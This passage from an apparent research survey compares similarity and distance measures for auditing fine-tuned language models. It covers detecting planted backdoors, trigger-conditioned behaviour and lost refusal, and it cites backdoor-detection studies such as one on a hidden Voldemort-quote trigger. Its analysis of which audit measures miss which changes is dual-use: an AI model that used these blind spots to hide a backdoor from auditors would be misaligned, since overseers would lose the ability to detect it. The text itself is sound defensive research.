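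CKA = Σcᵢ² / √(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²)

NBS = Σ|cᵢ| / √(Σaᵢ Σbᵢ)

We use a Gaussian kernel for MMD. The median distance between two activations is about 17, so we set σ to 17, following the median rule. The kernel value between two base activations then averages 0.5464.

All these scores assume an unlimited supply of prompts. With few prompts, CKA would also need the debiasing that Murphy and colleagues describe.

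### A constant shift and a swap

The first change adds 3 to coordinate 3 on every prompt. Centring removes it, so CKA and NBS stay at 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Every activation moves by the same vector, so W₁, W₂ and the paired displacement are all 3. The average kernel value is 0.5464 within each model and 0.5380 between the two, so MMD² is 2 × (0.5464 − 0.5380), or about 0.017.

The second change swaps coordinates 1 and 3. Relabelling coordinates doesn't affect CKA, and neither does rotation or reflection, so CKA and NBS are again 1. But the standard deviation of coordinate 1 falls from 10 to 1, and that of coordinate 3 rises from 1 to 10. Each change contributes 9² to W₂², so W₂ is √162, or about 12.7. The average kernel value between the models is 0.5285, so MMD² is 0.036.

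The paired displacement is larger than W₂. On each prompt, coordinates 1 and 3 both change by the difference between their old values. That difference has a variance of 101, so the root-mean-square displacement is √202, or about 14.2.

### Two changes to the harmfulness coordinate

The third change flips the sign of coordinate 2, so harmful prompts now have −1 and harmless ones +1. This is the reflection from the four-point example, now in 100 dimensions, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Half of the activations still have +1 and half −1, whatever their other coordinates, so MMD and the Wasserstein distance are 0 too.

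Comparing the old and new activations within each class reveals the change. The activations of all harmful prompts changed from +1 to −1, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new values is 2. It is also 2 for the harmless prompts. Each prompt's activation moved by a distance of 2, although the displacements average to zero over all prompts.

The fourth change replaces coordinate 2 with random signs that have nothing to do with harmfulness. A probe that reads this coordinate was always right before the change and is now right half the time. The covariance c₂ falls from 1 to 0, which gives

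CKA = 10,098 / 10,099 ≈ 0.9999

NBS = 198 / 199 ≈ 0.995

Cloos and colleagues derived these formulas for a component replaced by noise. CKA falls by 1/10,099 because it squares the variances. If coordinate 1 had a standard deviation of 50, which would not be extreme for a language model, CKA would fall by less than one millionth and NBS by 0.0004. Ding and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model, BERT, where CKA did not detect the loss of components until 97% of them were gone.

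MMD and the Wasserstein distance miss the scrambling because the cloud still has half its points at +1 and half at −1. Among harmful prompts alone, though, half the mass has to move from +1 to −1, a distance of 2, so W₁ is ½ × 2 = 1 and W₂ is √(½ × 4), or about 1.4.

### A shift on one prompt in a hundred

The last change adds 10 to coordinate 3 on a random 1% of prompts, much as a trigger might. The variance of coordinate 3 rises to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², which is 1.99, while its covariance with the old coordinate stays at 1. So

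CKA = √(10,099 / (10,098 + 1.99²)) ≈ 0.9999

NBS = √(199 / 199.99) ≈ 0.998

The distance between the averages is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Pairing each prompt with itself also gives an average distance of 0.1. W₁ can't be below the first value or above the second, so it is exactly 0.1. The root-mean-square displacement is √(0.01 × 10²) = 1. W₂ is lower, at about 0.74, because optimal transport matches the new positions to the activations that were already highest on coordinate 3, not to the ones that moved.

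MMD is the distance between the average embeddings of the original and fine-tuned activations. If 1% of prompts shift by 10 and the rest stay the same, the average moves only a hundredth as far as it would if every prompt shifted by 10. MMD² is therefore 10,000 times smaller, at 0.000017 instead of 0.17.

The distance is 10 on the affected prompts alone. Splitting the prompts into harmful and harmless does not isolate them, because the affected 1% is spread evenly over both classes.

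| Planted change | CKA | NBS | MMD² | W₂ | W₂ within each class | Paired displacement (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 on every prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.017 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coordinates 1 and 3 swapped | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Harmfulness sign flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmfulness sign scrambled | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shift of 10 on 1% of prompts | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.000017 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 (10 on those affected) |

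The similarity indices miss the shift and the swap, which the distributional distances detect easily. The distances miss the scrambling, which NBS detects weakly. Neither kind of measure detects the sign flip, so using CKA and a Wasserstein distance together still misses it.

Only the within-class distance and the paired displacement detect all five changes. They also detect changes that don't affect the model's answers. If every later weight matrix had been adjusted to compensate for the swap of coordinates 1 and 3, the answers would be the same, but the two measures would still be 12.7 and 14.2.

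### The zeros in a finite sample

The W₂ values of zero are for the complete distributions. An auditor who ran 450 prompts through both models would get a W₂ of 2 instead. With 100 coordinates, the closest two of the 450 base activations are about 11 apart, and the sign flip moves each activation by 2. That is less than half the smallest gap, so W₂ equals the root-mean-square displacement.

This helps only if both models ran the same prompts. With separate prompts, matched activations would be more than 10 apart on average with or without the sign flip. Shared prompts help MMD little here because the displacements of harmful and harmless prompts cancel in its averages, so even a test that swaps labels within pairs would miss the flip.

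### How the scores fall as fewer prompts change

If a shift of 10 affects a share ε of prompts, W₁ is proportional to ε, the root-mean-square displacement is proportional to √ε, and MMD² is proportional to ε². When ε is small, CKA and NBS fall below 1 by amounts roughly proportional to ε.

| Share affected | Fall in CKA | Fall in NBS | W₁ | Root-mean-square displacement | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
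| 10% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.000017 |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.00000017 |

The largest single displacement is about 10 in every row, as long as the input set contains at least one affected prompt. A rare trigger therefore weakens the signal in any average, but not for an auditor who looks at the top few displacements.

CKA can detect a rare change if the activations move far enough. If the same 1% of prompts moved by 100 instead of 10, the variance of coordinate 3 would rise to 100 and CKA would drop to 0.71, or to 0.01 at a distance of 1,000. Davari and colleagues proved that CKA collapses in this way when a subset of inputs moves far enough. MMD² hardly responds to the extra distance. It levels off at 0.00011, because a Gaussian kernel can't fall below zero however far apart two activations are. W₁ rises in proportion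 to the distance, to 1 and then 10.

### How many prompts MMD needs

The sample size needed to detect an MMD² of 0.000017 depends on how large the estimate gets by chance. Suppose each model runs on its own n prompts. If nothing had changed, the unbiased estimate for these activations would exceed about 0.7/n one time in twenty. A test at the 0.05 level therefore detects the rare shift half the time when 0.7/n = 0.000017, which takes about 40,000 prompts per model. Detecting the shift of 3 on every prompt at the same rate would take about 40 prompts per model.

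Inouzhe (2026), in *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses*, gives a rule that holds for any pair of distributions. With a Gaussian kernel and samples of equal size, the test rejects at the 0.05 level once

n > 2 × (2.73 / MMD)²

Here MMD is √0.000017, or about 0.0042, so the rule requires roughly 860,000 prompts per model. This is much higher than the figure for the permutation test because the rule's threshold has to cover the worst case, whereas a permutation test sets its threshold from the activations being compared. Both figures grow as 1/ε², so detecting a trigger that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many prompts.

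Better kernels mainly reduce the required sample size by a constant factor. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines kernels of several bandwidths and analyses a mixture of the same form, in which a share δ of one sample comes from a new distribution. In simulations with 100 points per sample and up to 150 dimensions, the combined test was clearly more powerful than a single-kernel test. In theory, it starts to detect the mixture when δ is on the order of 1/√N, where N is the total number of points, so the required sample size still grows as 1/δ².

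A test that counts unusual activations can do much better when the affected activations are far from the rest. In the example, a base activation almost never exceeds 5 on coordinate 3, but about 1% of fine-tuned ones do. With 500 prompts per model, we would expect about five such activations, all from the fine-tuned model. If the model labels were assigned at random, all five would be labeled fine-tuned only once in 32 times. This test therefore needs about 500 prompts to detect the change, rather than 40,000.

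However, the auditor has to know which coordinate to look at, or learn it from part of the data. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) found the same advantage for a test based on estimated density ratios. When the contamination was moderately or strongly distinct, the smallest share that MMD could detect shrank as 1/√n, while the rate for the density-ratio test approached 1/n. MMD did better when the signal was weak and the sample was small.

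Comparing each prompt's activations before and after fine-tuning makes it possible to detect a change without knowing its direction. In the example, unaffected prompts have a displacement of exactly zero, so a single non-zero displacement reveals the change, and finding one takes 100 prompts on average. Real fine-tuning moves every activation a little, so the displacements of affected prompts have to stand out from many small ones. This can still work with few prompts. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses a filtered displacement on 10 to 30 prompts to flag contaminated fine-tunes.

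Subtracting activations requires the two models' axes to correspond. If they don't, an auditor can still score each prompt separately. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) defines PNKA as the cosine between row i of one model's Gram matrix and row i of the other's. It measures whether prompt i has kept its position relative to the other prompts.

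For a prompt with 10 on coordinate 1, 0 on coordinate 3 and typical values elsewhere, PNKA with centred activations is about 0.990 if the rare shift affects the prompt and above 0.9999 if it doesn't. CKA averages away even this small difference. After the sign flip, PNKA is 1 for every prompt because, like CKA, it is unaffected by reflections.

### If no prompt contains the trigger

Suppose the rare shift happens only on prompts that contain a particular phrase, none of the auditor's prompts contain it, and fine-tuning changed nothing else. Then X and Y are identical, so no measure can find a difference, even with a better kernel or conditioning on harmfulness.

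The result still gives an upper bound on how common the trigger is. If a share q of prompts from the auditor's source set it off, the probability that none of n prompts does so is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 1,000 prompts and a q of 0.3%, that probability is about 5%. An auditor who sees no displacement on 1,000 prompts can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of prompts from that source are affected. This bound doesn't help if an attacker has chosen a phrase that ordinary text never contains.

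Even this modest assurance depends on pairing. Inouzhe studies total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It equals the share of each distribution that has no counterpart in the other, which is 1% for the rare shift. Separate samples can show that this share is large but never that it is small. Inouzhe proves that if an upper limit is right at least 95% of the time for every pair of distributions, it must be 1 or more at least 95% of the time when the two are the same uniform distribution. Such a limit is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

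The proof works even for distributions on a line segment with bounded densities, because the difference between two distributions can be too fine to detect from the sample. Inouzhe gives a sequence of distributions whose densities oscillate faster and faster. Their total variation distance from a uniform distribution stays at ½, but their MMD from it shrinks towards zero under any fixed kernel.

With paired prompts, the share of prompts whose activations differ is an upper limit on total variation, and an auditor can estimate that share by counting. A real fine-tune changes nearly all activations slightly, so the auditor has to count displacements above a chosen size and can reach only the weaker conclusion that large changes are rare.

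### The case for class-conditional distances

The sign flip and the scrambling don't show up in the overall cloud because wherever one class loses points, the other gains them. Measuring the distance within each class avoids this cancellation and, unlike the paired displacement, doesn't require running both models on the same prompts.

The Wasserstein distance works poorly when the models are given separate prompts, because sampling error hides a movement of 2. MMD works better if it is computed within the harmful class. There, the sign flip gives an MMD² of 0.0076, which a test can detect half the time with about 90 harmful prompts per model. The scrambling gives an MMD² a quarter as large, so the same detection rate takes about 370 prompts per model. The overall MMD can't detect either change, however many prompts are used.

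Conditioning helps a similarity index much less. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists a class-conditional version of CKA among the variants of the score. But coordinate 2 has the same value on all harmful prompts, so if we compute CKA on those prompts alone, centring removes the coordinate and CKA misses the sign flip. The position of the whole class identifies the flip, and any score that centres each class discards that position.

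The flip leaves the overall cloud unchanged only because the classes are equal in size. If 10% of the prompts were harmful, 80% of the mass would have to cross from −1 to +1, and the overall W₁ would be 1.6, though CKA would still be 1. An auditor who can't label prompts reliably could therefore use a deliberately unbalanced set of prompts to detect the flip with the overall W₁.

If a share η of prompts has the wrong label, the within-class W₁ for the sign flip falls from 2 to 2(1 − 2η), so a 10% error rate reduces it to 1.6. Labels that don't match the change are a more serious problem. Sorting by language or topic would leave harmful and harmless prompts mixed in every group, which would hide the flip. Trying many groupings also produces false alarms, since an auditor who tests 20 categories at the 0.05 level should expect one positive result even if nothing has changed.

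Some evidence suggests that class-conditional distances are related to behaviour. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) measures the distances between subgroups of the same class in a classifier's representations. Where subgroups were nearly indistinguishable, changing their proportions in the fine-tuning data had little effect on accuracy. The study compares groups inside one model, so it supports the method only indirectly. Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and the Fréchet distance gave correlated results, which suggests that the choice of distance mattered less than measuring within classes.

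An auditor can also sort prompts by the models' outputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on clean data and on data with wrong labels, typing errors or bad grammar. The researchers then split the test inputs by whether the clean and noisy fine-tunes gave the same prediction. In most cases the internal difference was larger where the predictions differed, but it was also present where they agreed.

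*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tried the same kind of split on robust models and found nearly the opposite. Three global similarity measures were higher on inputs where two models disagreed. Only a measure based on each input's nearest neighbours was lower there, and the drop was moderate. Splitting inputs by outcome therefore doesn't reliably locate the change. Two models can give different answers because of a small movement near a decision boundary, and similarity scores give such movements no special weight.

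### What the example leaves out

Real coordinates are correlated, so some of the exact zeros in the table disappear. Suppose that harmful prompts also tend to score higher on coordinate 1, giving coordinates 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.3. Flipping the sign of coordinate 2 makes this correlation negative, which tilts the cloud the other way. By the Gaussian formula, W₂ is then at least 0.6 instead of 0. CKA is still 1, because the flip is a reflection whether or not the coordinates are correlated. The shared blind spot is therefore less complete in practice than in the table, but the resulting W₂ signal is much smaller than the distance of 2 that points move within each class.

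The example also covers only one layer, and later layers respond non-linearly to its output. Suppose a later component switches on only when coordinate 3 exceeds 4. This happens on about one prompt in 30,000 in the base model and on 16% of prompts after the constant shift of 3, even though CKA is 1. If no later weight reads coordinate 3, the same shift has no effect. Every measure gives the same result in both cases, because none of them uses the later weights.

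The example also doesn't show whether a change affects behaviour. It treats coordinate 2 as the safety-relevant one because it separates harmful from harmless prompts, but a model can keep that separation and still stop refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained a linear probe on a safe model and applied it unchanged to the model after a fine-tuning attack. Across 24 Llama comparisons, the probe still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.997. Base models without safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98. The distinction evidently comes from pretraining, so finding it intact is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful prompts.

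## Which measured differences come from something other than the behaviour of interest?

A two-sample test can show that a fine-tuned model differs from its base, but harmless training is enough to produce that result. A more useful null hypothesis is that the model has changed no more than it would have under harmless training. Testing this requires examples of harmless training and measuring both models in the same way.

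### Harmless fine-tunes as a reference

The direct approach is to fine-tune the same base model B times on harmless data, measure the change each time, and see where the suspect model falls among the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a p-value for comparisons of this kind, although its reference models are networks with random weights. With harmless fine-tunes in their place, it becomes:

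p = (1 + number of reference models that changed at least as much as the suspect) / (B + 1)

This is the permutation test's formula with retrained models in place of shuffled labels. With B reference fine-tunes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes 19 fine-tunes and 0.01 takes 99. Running more prompts through the models doesn't lower this limit.

The choice of reference can decide the result. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes on BERT's activations told positive from negative film reviews better than guessing at every layer. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Beating guessing was therefore not enough to show that a layer had learned something about sentiment.

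For a fine-tuned model, the p-value is valid only if a harmless suspect model would look like one more member of the reference set. If the suspect was trained on 100,000 examples and the references on 1,000, the suspect will probably stand out regardless of what it learned. LoRA and full fine-tuning need separate references because they can change the weights by very different amounts. An auditor who doesn't know the suspect's training recipe can at least match the references to the size of its weight change, which is easy to compute from the weights before and after fine-tuning.

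Repeating the same fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds shows the minimum variation to expect. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, CKA was at least 0.890 between models trained on the same clean data with different seeds. Models trained on wrong labels scored far below that range, between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean ones. A subtler change that left CKA at 0.92 would have been indistinguishable from a change of seed. Different harmless datasets should add further variation, so a reference set that varies only the seed will produce too many false positives.

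The results of harmful training recipes also vary with the seed. The same study trained Llama-2 on sentiment data with 40% of the labels flipped, using three extra seeds. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with about 94% after clean training. Testing a detector on a single deliberately damaged model may therefore reveal more about that run than about the kind of damage.

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, built a full detector from repeated clean fine-tunes. Their method, MIST, looks for Trojans, another name for backdoors, in classifiers that receive regular updates. It works in four steps:

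1. Train a model on trusted data and fine-tune it on more trusted data, then repeat the whole process several times.
2. Summarise each model's pre-activations, the values that enter a layer's non-linear function, as a histogram.
3. Measure how far the histograms move during each clean fine-tune, and compute the mean and covariance of these distances.
4. Flag a new update if its distance is too far from that mean, relative to the covariance.

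The covariance scales deviations by how much harmless updates vary at each layer. If they vary ten times as much at one layer as at another, a deviation of the same size counts for a tenth as much there. Across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, MIST was right 95% of the time after one update, using only clean test inputs. After several harmless updates, its accuracy fell to 89% because the model had drifted from the checkpoint the references started from. The histograms also don't record which neuron is which, so MIST would miss the earlier planted change in which two coordinates swapped values.

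Training dozens of reference fine-tunes of a large language model takes a lot of compute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) need only one. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to match the suspect model's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained copy reproduces the suspect model's general drift, but not behaviour that none of those prompts triggers. They then run new prompts through both models and score each prompt by how much the activations still differ.

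One test used a Qwen model that produced a Voldemort quotation whenever the user effusively praised Harry Potter. Triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above held-out ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy. Triggering prompts for that backdoor scored 7.0, and near misses scored 3.7.

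The copy learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, harmful or not. If fine-tuning had shifted the activations on every prompt by 3 units along the refusal direction, the copy would learn that shift and the remaining difference would be close to zero. Activation matching therefore suits detecting hidden, conditional behaviour, while comparing against a set of harmless fine-tunes is better for detecting broad changes.

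### The chat template

Even with a perfect reference set, a comparison can mislead if the two models received different text. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking and where the answer should begin. Models that have only been pretrained have no such template, so researchers usually give them the bare request. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows how much of the apparent effect of safety training can come from this mismatch.

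Nakamura compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, recording the activation of the last prompt token. Each model ran every prompt both with and without the template. This allows four matrices of differences, each with one column per harmful request:

- Naive: the fine-tuned model with the template minus the base model without it.
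- Template-controlled: the fine-tuned model minus the base model, both with the template.
- Within-model: the fine-tuned model with the template minus the same model without it.
- Difference-in-differences: the template-controlled difference on each harmful request minus its average on the harmless questions.

Nakamura calculated the effective rank of these matrices, which is the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the squared length of the differences. Nakamura also calculated the top singular vector, the single direction that accounts for the largest share of that squared length, and compared it with the refusal direction. The refusal direction is the fine-tuned model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless questions. Nakamura gives effective rank as a share of the model's width, but the table shows it as a number of directions.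 All figures are averages over layers.

| Difference | Effective rank (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) | Cosine with refusal direction (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46, 34, 34 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 12, 17, 16 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.18 |
| Within-model | 54, 60, 40 | – |
| Difference-in-differences | 41, 43, 59 | 0.77, 0.86, 0.50 |

The naive comparison inflated the effective rank 3.9-fold for Llama, 2.0-fold for Gemma and 2.2-fold for Qwen. This may be partly because the last token of a bare request is a different word or punctuation mark each time, whereas the last token of a templated request is usually the same marker. The naive matrix would then compare activations from different tokens. This mismatch would also affect the displacements and Wasserstein distances in earlier sections.

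Giving both models the template corrected the rank but hardly changed the cosine. Both models now receive the same tokens, but only the chat model was trained to use the markers, so training moves the representations of all prompts, harmful or not, in much the same way. Suppose training moves each harmful request by 10 units along a general "chat" direction and 3 along the refusal direction, and moves each harmless question by only the 10. All the harmful displacements are identical, so the rank is 1. But the top singular vector points along (10, 3), and its cosine with the refusal direction is 3/√109, or about 0.29. Subtracting the average harmless displacement leaves (0, 3), which lies along the refusal direction.

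Real displacements also vary from prompt to prompt. When Nakamura subtracted the average displacement from the template-controlled matrix, the effective rank rose to between 76 and 80 in all three models. The earlier ranks of 12 to 17 were low mainly because one large shared shift supplied most of the squared length, so they are weak evidence of how many directions the safety-related change occupies. Low rank isn't specific to safety either, since contrasts such as English and French gave effective ranks of roughly 31 to 37 in Llama and Gemma.

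The recovery of the refusal direction is partly built into the calculation. Averaged over the harmful requests, the difference-in-differences equals the fine-tuned model's refusal direction minus the same harmful-minus-harmless difference in the base model. If the base model had the same average activation for both kinds of prompt, the match would be exact. The high cosines therefore confirm that the subtraction removes the shared shift, but they aren't independent evidence that training created a refusal direction. Nakamura also ran a behavioural test, removing directions and counting refusals, but it used the leading directions of the template-controlled matrix.

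Difference-in-differences also assumes that, without the change of interest, the representations of both kinds of prompt would have shifted by the same vector. Nakamura's harmful prompts are requests and the harmless ones are factual questions, so the contrast may partly reflect a difference in how fine-tuning shifts requests and questions, regardless of harm. Harmless requests worded like the harmful ones would be a stricter control.

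The confound is easiest to avoid when the base model is also a chat model, because both models can use the same template. The auditor still has to check that the developer hasn't changed the template, since some templates insert a default system message. Leaving the template out for both models, as Tsatsos did, is also a fair comparison, but it measures the chat model in a setting that is rare in actual use, and the model may refuse less readily there.

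### Where zero lies on a similarity scale

CKA is not the only similarity score on which unrelated activations can land well above zero, and many of the others have no debiased version. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each base activation is paired with the fine-tuned activation for a random prompt, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
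3. Rank all 201 scores from lowest to highest and call the 191st τ. Unrelated activations would exceed τ at most 5% of the time.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If τ is 0.90, raw scores of 0.98 and 0.95, which look nearly the same, become 0.8 and 0.5.

Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates similarity scores. Researchers comparing two models often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,024 would typically lie 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and deeper models would get higher maximums just by having more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest score, and repeat, then compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Using the same shuffle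 for every layer preserves the dependence between neighbouring layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for the search.

Calibration weakened some of the evidence for a well-known finding that vision and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. Across 204 pairs of such models, it reduced the correlation between the highest CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score based on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

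Calibration tests scores against the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. This limits its use for a fine-tuned model and its base, because hardly anyone doubts that they are related. Calibration makes scores from different layers and widths comparable, but only comparison with other fine-tunes can show whether a calibrated 0.8 is unusual.

### Testing every layer and every direction

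An auditor who doesn't know where a change lies will want to test every layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the auditor tests one direction in each at the 0.05 level. If nothing unusual has happened and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. With 50 directions per layer, the auditor runs 1,600 tests and should expect about 80 false alarms.

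*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper runs a similar test on an untrained BERT model with random weights. It correlates every principal component at every layer with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and some components pass the 0.05 significance threshold.

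The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy for running many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,600 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.00003. A permutation test needs at least 31,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, which is feasible because each shuffle takes little compute. Getting the same p-value from reference fine-tunes would require at least 31,999 training runs.

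Comparing each model's largest result avoids this, as it did for layer pairs. The auditor puts all 1,600 measurements on a common scale, using the mean and spread across the suspect and the references, and records the largest value for each model. If the suspect's largest value exceeds those of all 19 references, p is 0.05, however many layers and directions were searched. The mean and spread have to include the suspect, because leaving it out would treat it differently from the references and make it more likely to stand out by chance.

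Correcting for a wide search reduces the power to detect a real change. In a single one-sided test, a change 3 standard deviations above the average has a p-value of about 0.001. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests, a change must be 4 standard deviations above the average to be significant. An auditor who cares about refusal therefore does better to choose one layer and the refusal direction in advance. Alternatively, the auditor can search on half of the prompts and test the best candidate on the other half. This guards against chance differences between prompts, but not against harmless changes that appear in both halves.

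The count should also include analyses left out of the final report. Trying three measures, four kernel bandwidths and two ways of combining tokens gives 24 chances to find a difference, even at a single layer.

### Which inputs and which tokens

The choice of inputs affects both whether a change appears and how large it is. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tried to detect backdoors from the length of the paired displacement at a middle layer. The researchers set a threshold slightly above the 98th percentile of lengths for 5,000 ordinary user prompts, and flagged any prompt that exceeded it. Malicious prompts without the trigger produced longer displacements than ordinary text, and sometimes longer ones than malicious prompts with the trigger, so the method raised too many false alarms to be practical.

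The models in that experiment had been through safety training and poisoning together, and both moved the activations on malicious prompts. Poisoning caused the larger displacement in some models and safety training in others. Ordinary prompts were the wrong baseline, because even without poisoning, safety training moves the activations on malicious prompts further than those on ordinary prompts. A fairer test would compare malicious prompts with other malicious prompts, as a class-conditional distance does, and would also measure both groups in models trained without poisoning.

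Choosing inputs by whether two models' predictions agree has a comparably large effect on the models' measured similarity. For a Qwen2 sentiment model trained with 40% wrong labels, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports a final-layer CKA with the clean model of 0.260 on inputs where the predictions differed and 0.612 on the rest.

The measured difference also depends on which tokens in each prompt are compared. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a change that affects only a few of them. If fine-tuning moves the activation at the last of 40 tokens by 10 units and leaves the others unchanged, the average moves by only 0.25. The last token of a chat prompt is a natural place to measure a change in refusal, because the model begins its answer from there, but a change that appears only later in the answer may not show up at that token.

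### Low similarity between ordinary fine-tunes

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, show how much can depend on the token. They fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using between 5 and 10 million sentence pairs for each. To compare the models, they averaged activations over either the English source sentence or its translation, then computed linear CKA. At the last of the 36 layers, the scores were:

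| Fine-tuned to translate into | CKA with base, source | CKA with base, translation | Average CKA with the other three, source | Average CKA with the other three, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Bengali | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Tamil | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Telugu | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Two ordinary translation models can thus look almost identical or almost unrelated, depending on which half of the text the researcher selects. The choice of layer matters just as much, because one layer earlier, similarity with the base model on the translated text was still between 0.85 and 0.88. Averaging over the last nine layers hides the drop, giving a mean similarity of 0.80 between fine-tuned models on translated text.

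Gain and colleagues also trained models to translate in the opposite direction, from the four Indian languages into English. Last-layer similarity between these fine-tuned models was 0.78 to 0.89 on the translation and 0.43 to 0.62 on the source. In both directions, similarity was higher on the English text, which all the models had in common.

The low scores reflect a real difference in behaviour. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, the English-to-Hindi model scored 29 for Hindi and less than 0.5 for each of the other three languages. A model that has learned to write Hindi should differ from one that has learned to write Tamil, especially at the layer that feeds directly into the choice of the next word. An auditor who flagged every CKA below 0.5 would flag all four models for behaviour their developers intended.

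Gain and colleagues measured translation but not refusals, so these models could also have lost some safety behaviour. The low scores wouldn't be evidence of such a loss, because learning a new output language could produce them by itself. To test for a loss, an auditor could train several English-to-Tamil models on clean data and compare a suspect English-to-Tamil model with them on harmful requests, at the same layer and tokens.

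## Where in the network did the change happen, and is that where it matters?

A distance between X and Y describes one layer. Computing it at every layer shows how the change varies with depth, and a researcher can make similar maps of attention heads or of directions within a layer. Experiments that alter the network and measure the effect on its output often show that the new behaviour comes from somewhere other than the place that changed most.

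### Why change carries forward

If hₗ is the activation after layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer adds, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the residual stream as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Let a prime mark the fine-tuned model. The paired displacement δₗ = h′ₗ − hₗ then splits into three parts:

δₗ = δₗ₋₁ + [F′ₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(h′ₗ₋₁)] + [Fₗ(h′ₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)]

The term δₗ₋₁ is the displacement from earlier layers. The first bracket is the effect of the layer's new weights, and the second is the old weights' response to the changed input. *TuCo* (2025) isolates the first bracket by running both versions of a layer on the same activation from the fine-tuned model.

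Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 5 of a 32-layer model, moving the activation by 3 units, and later layers do not react to the shift. The displacement is then 3 at all 28 layers from layer 5 onward, but the first bracket is nonzero only at layer 5.

A shift at one layer usually changes what later layers compute. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* estimates the net effect on the final residual stream by multiplying the shift by a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the final residual stream responds to small changes at a given layer. Depending on its direction, a shift of 3 units may grow on the way to the output or almost vanish.

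### Change by depth in 240 training runs

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured how the changes from fine-tuning varied with depth in 240 runs. The runs used 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including encoders such as BERT, decoders such as GPT-2, a state-space model and a recurrent network. Billa ran 290 mathematical and relational inputs through each model before and after training, averaged the activations over tokens, and compared them at seven depths between 10% and 100% of the way through the network.

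Billa measured change with 1 − CKA and the Procrustes distance. He centred and scaled the activations first, so the Procrustes distance runs from 0 to √2 (about 1.41). A straight line fitted to the seven values has a positive slope if change tends to increase toward the output. Of the 240 runs, the main set of 190 covered ordinary training and common variants, such as LoRA or freezing the lower half of the network. The slope was positive on both measures in 189 of these runs and slightly negative in the other.

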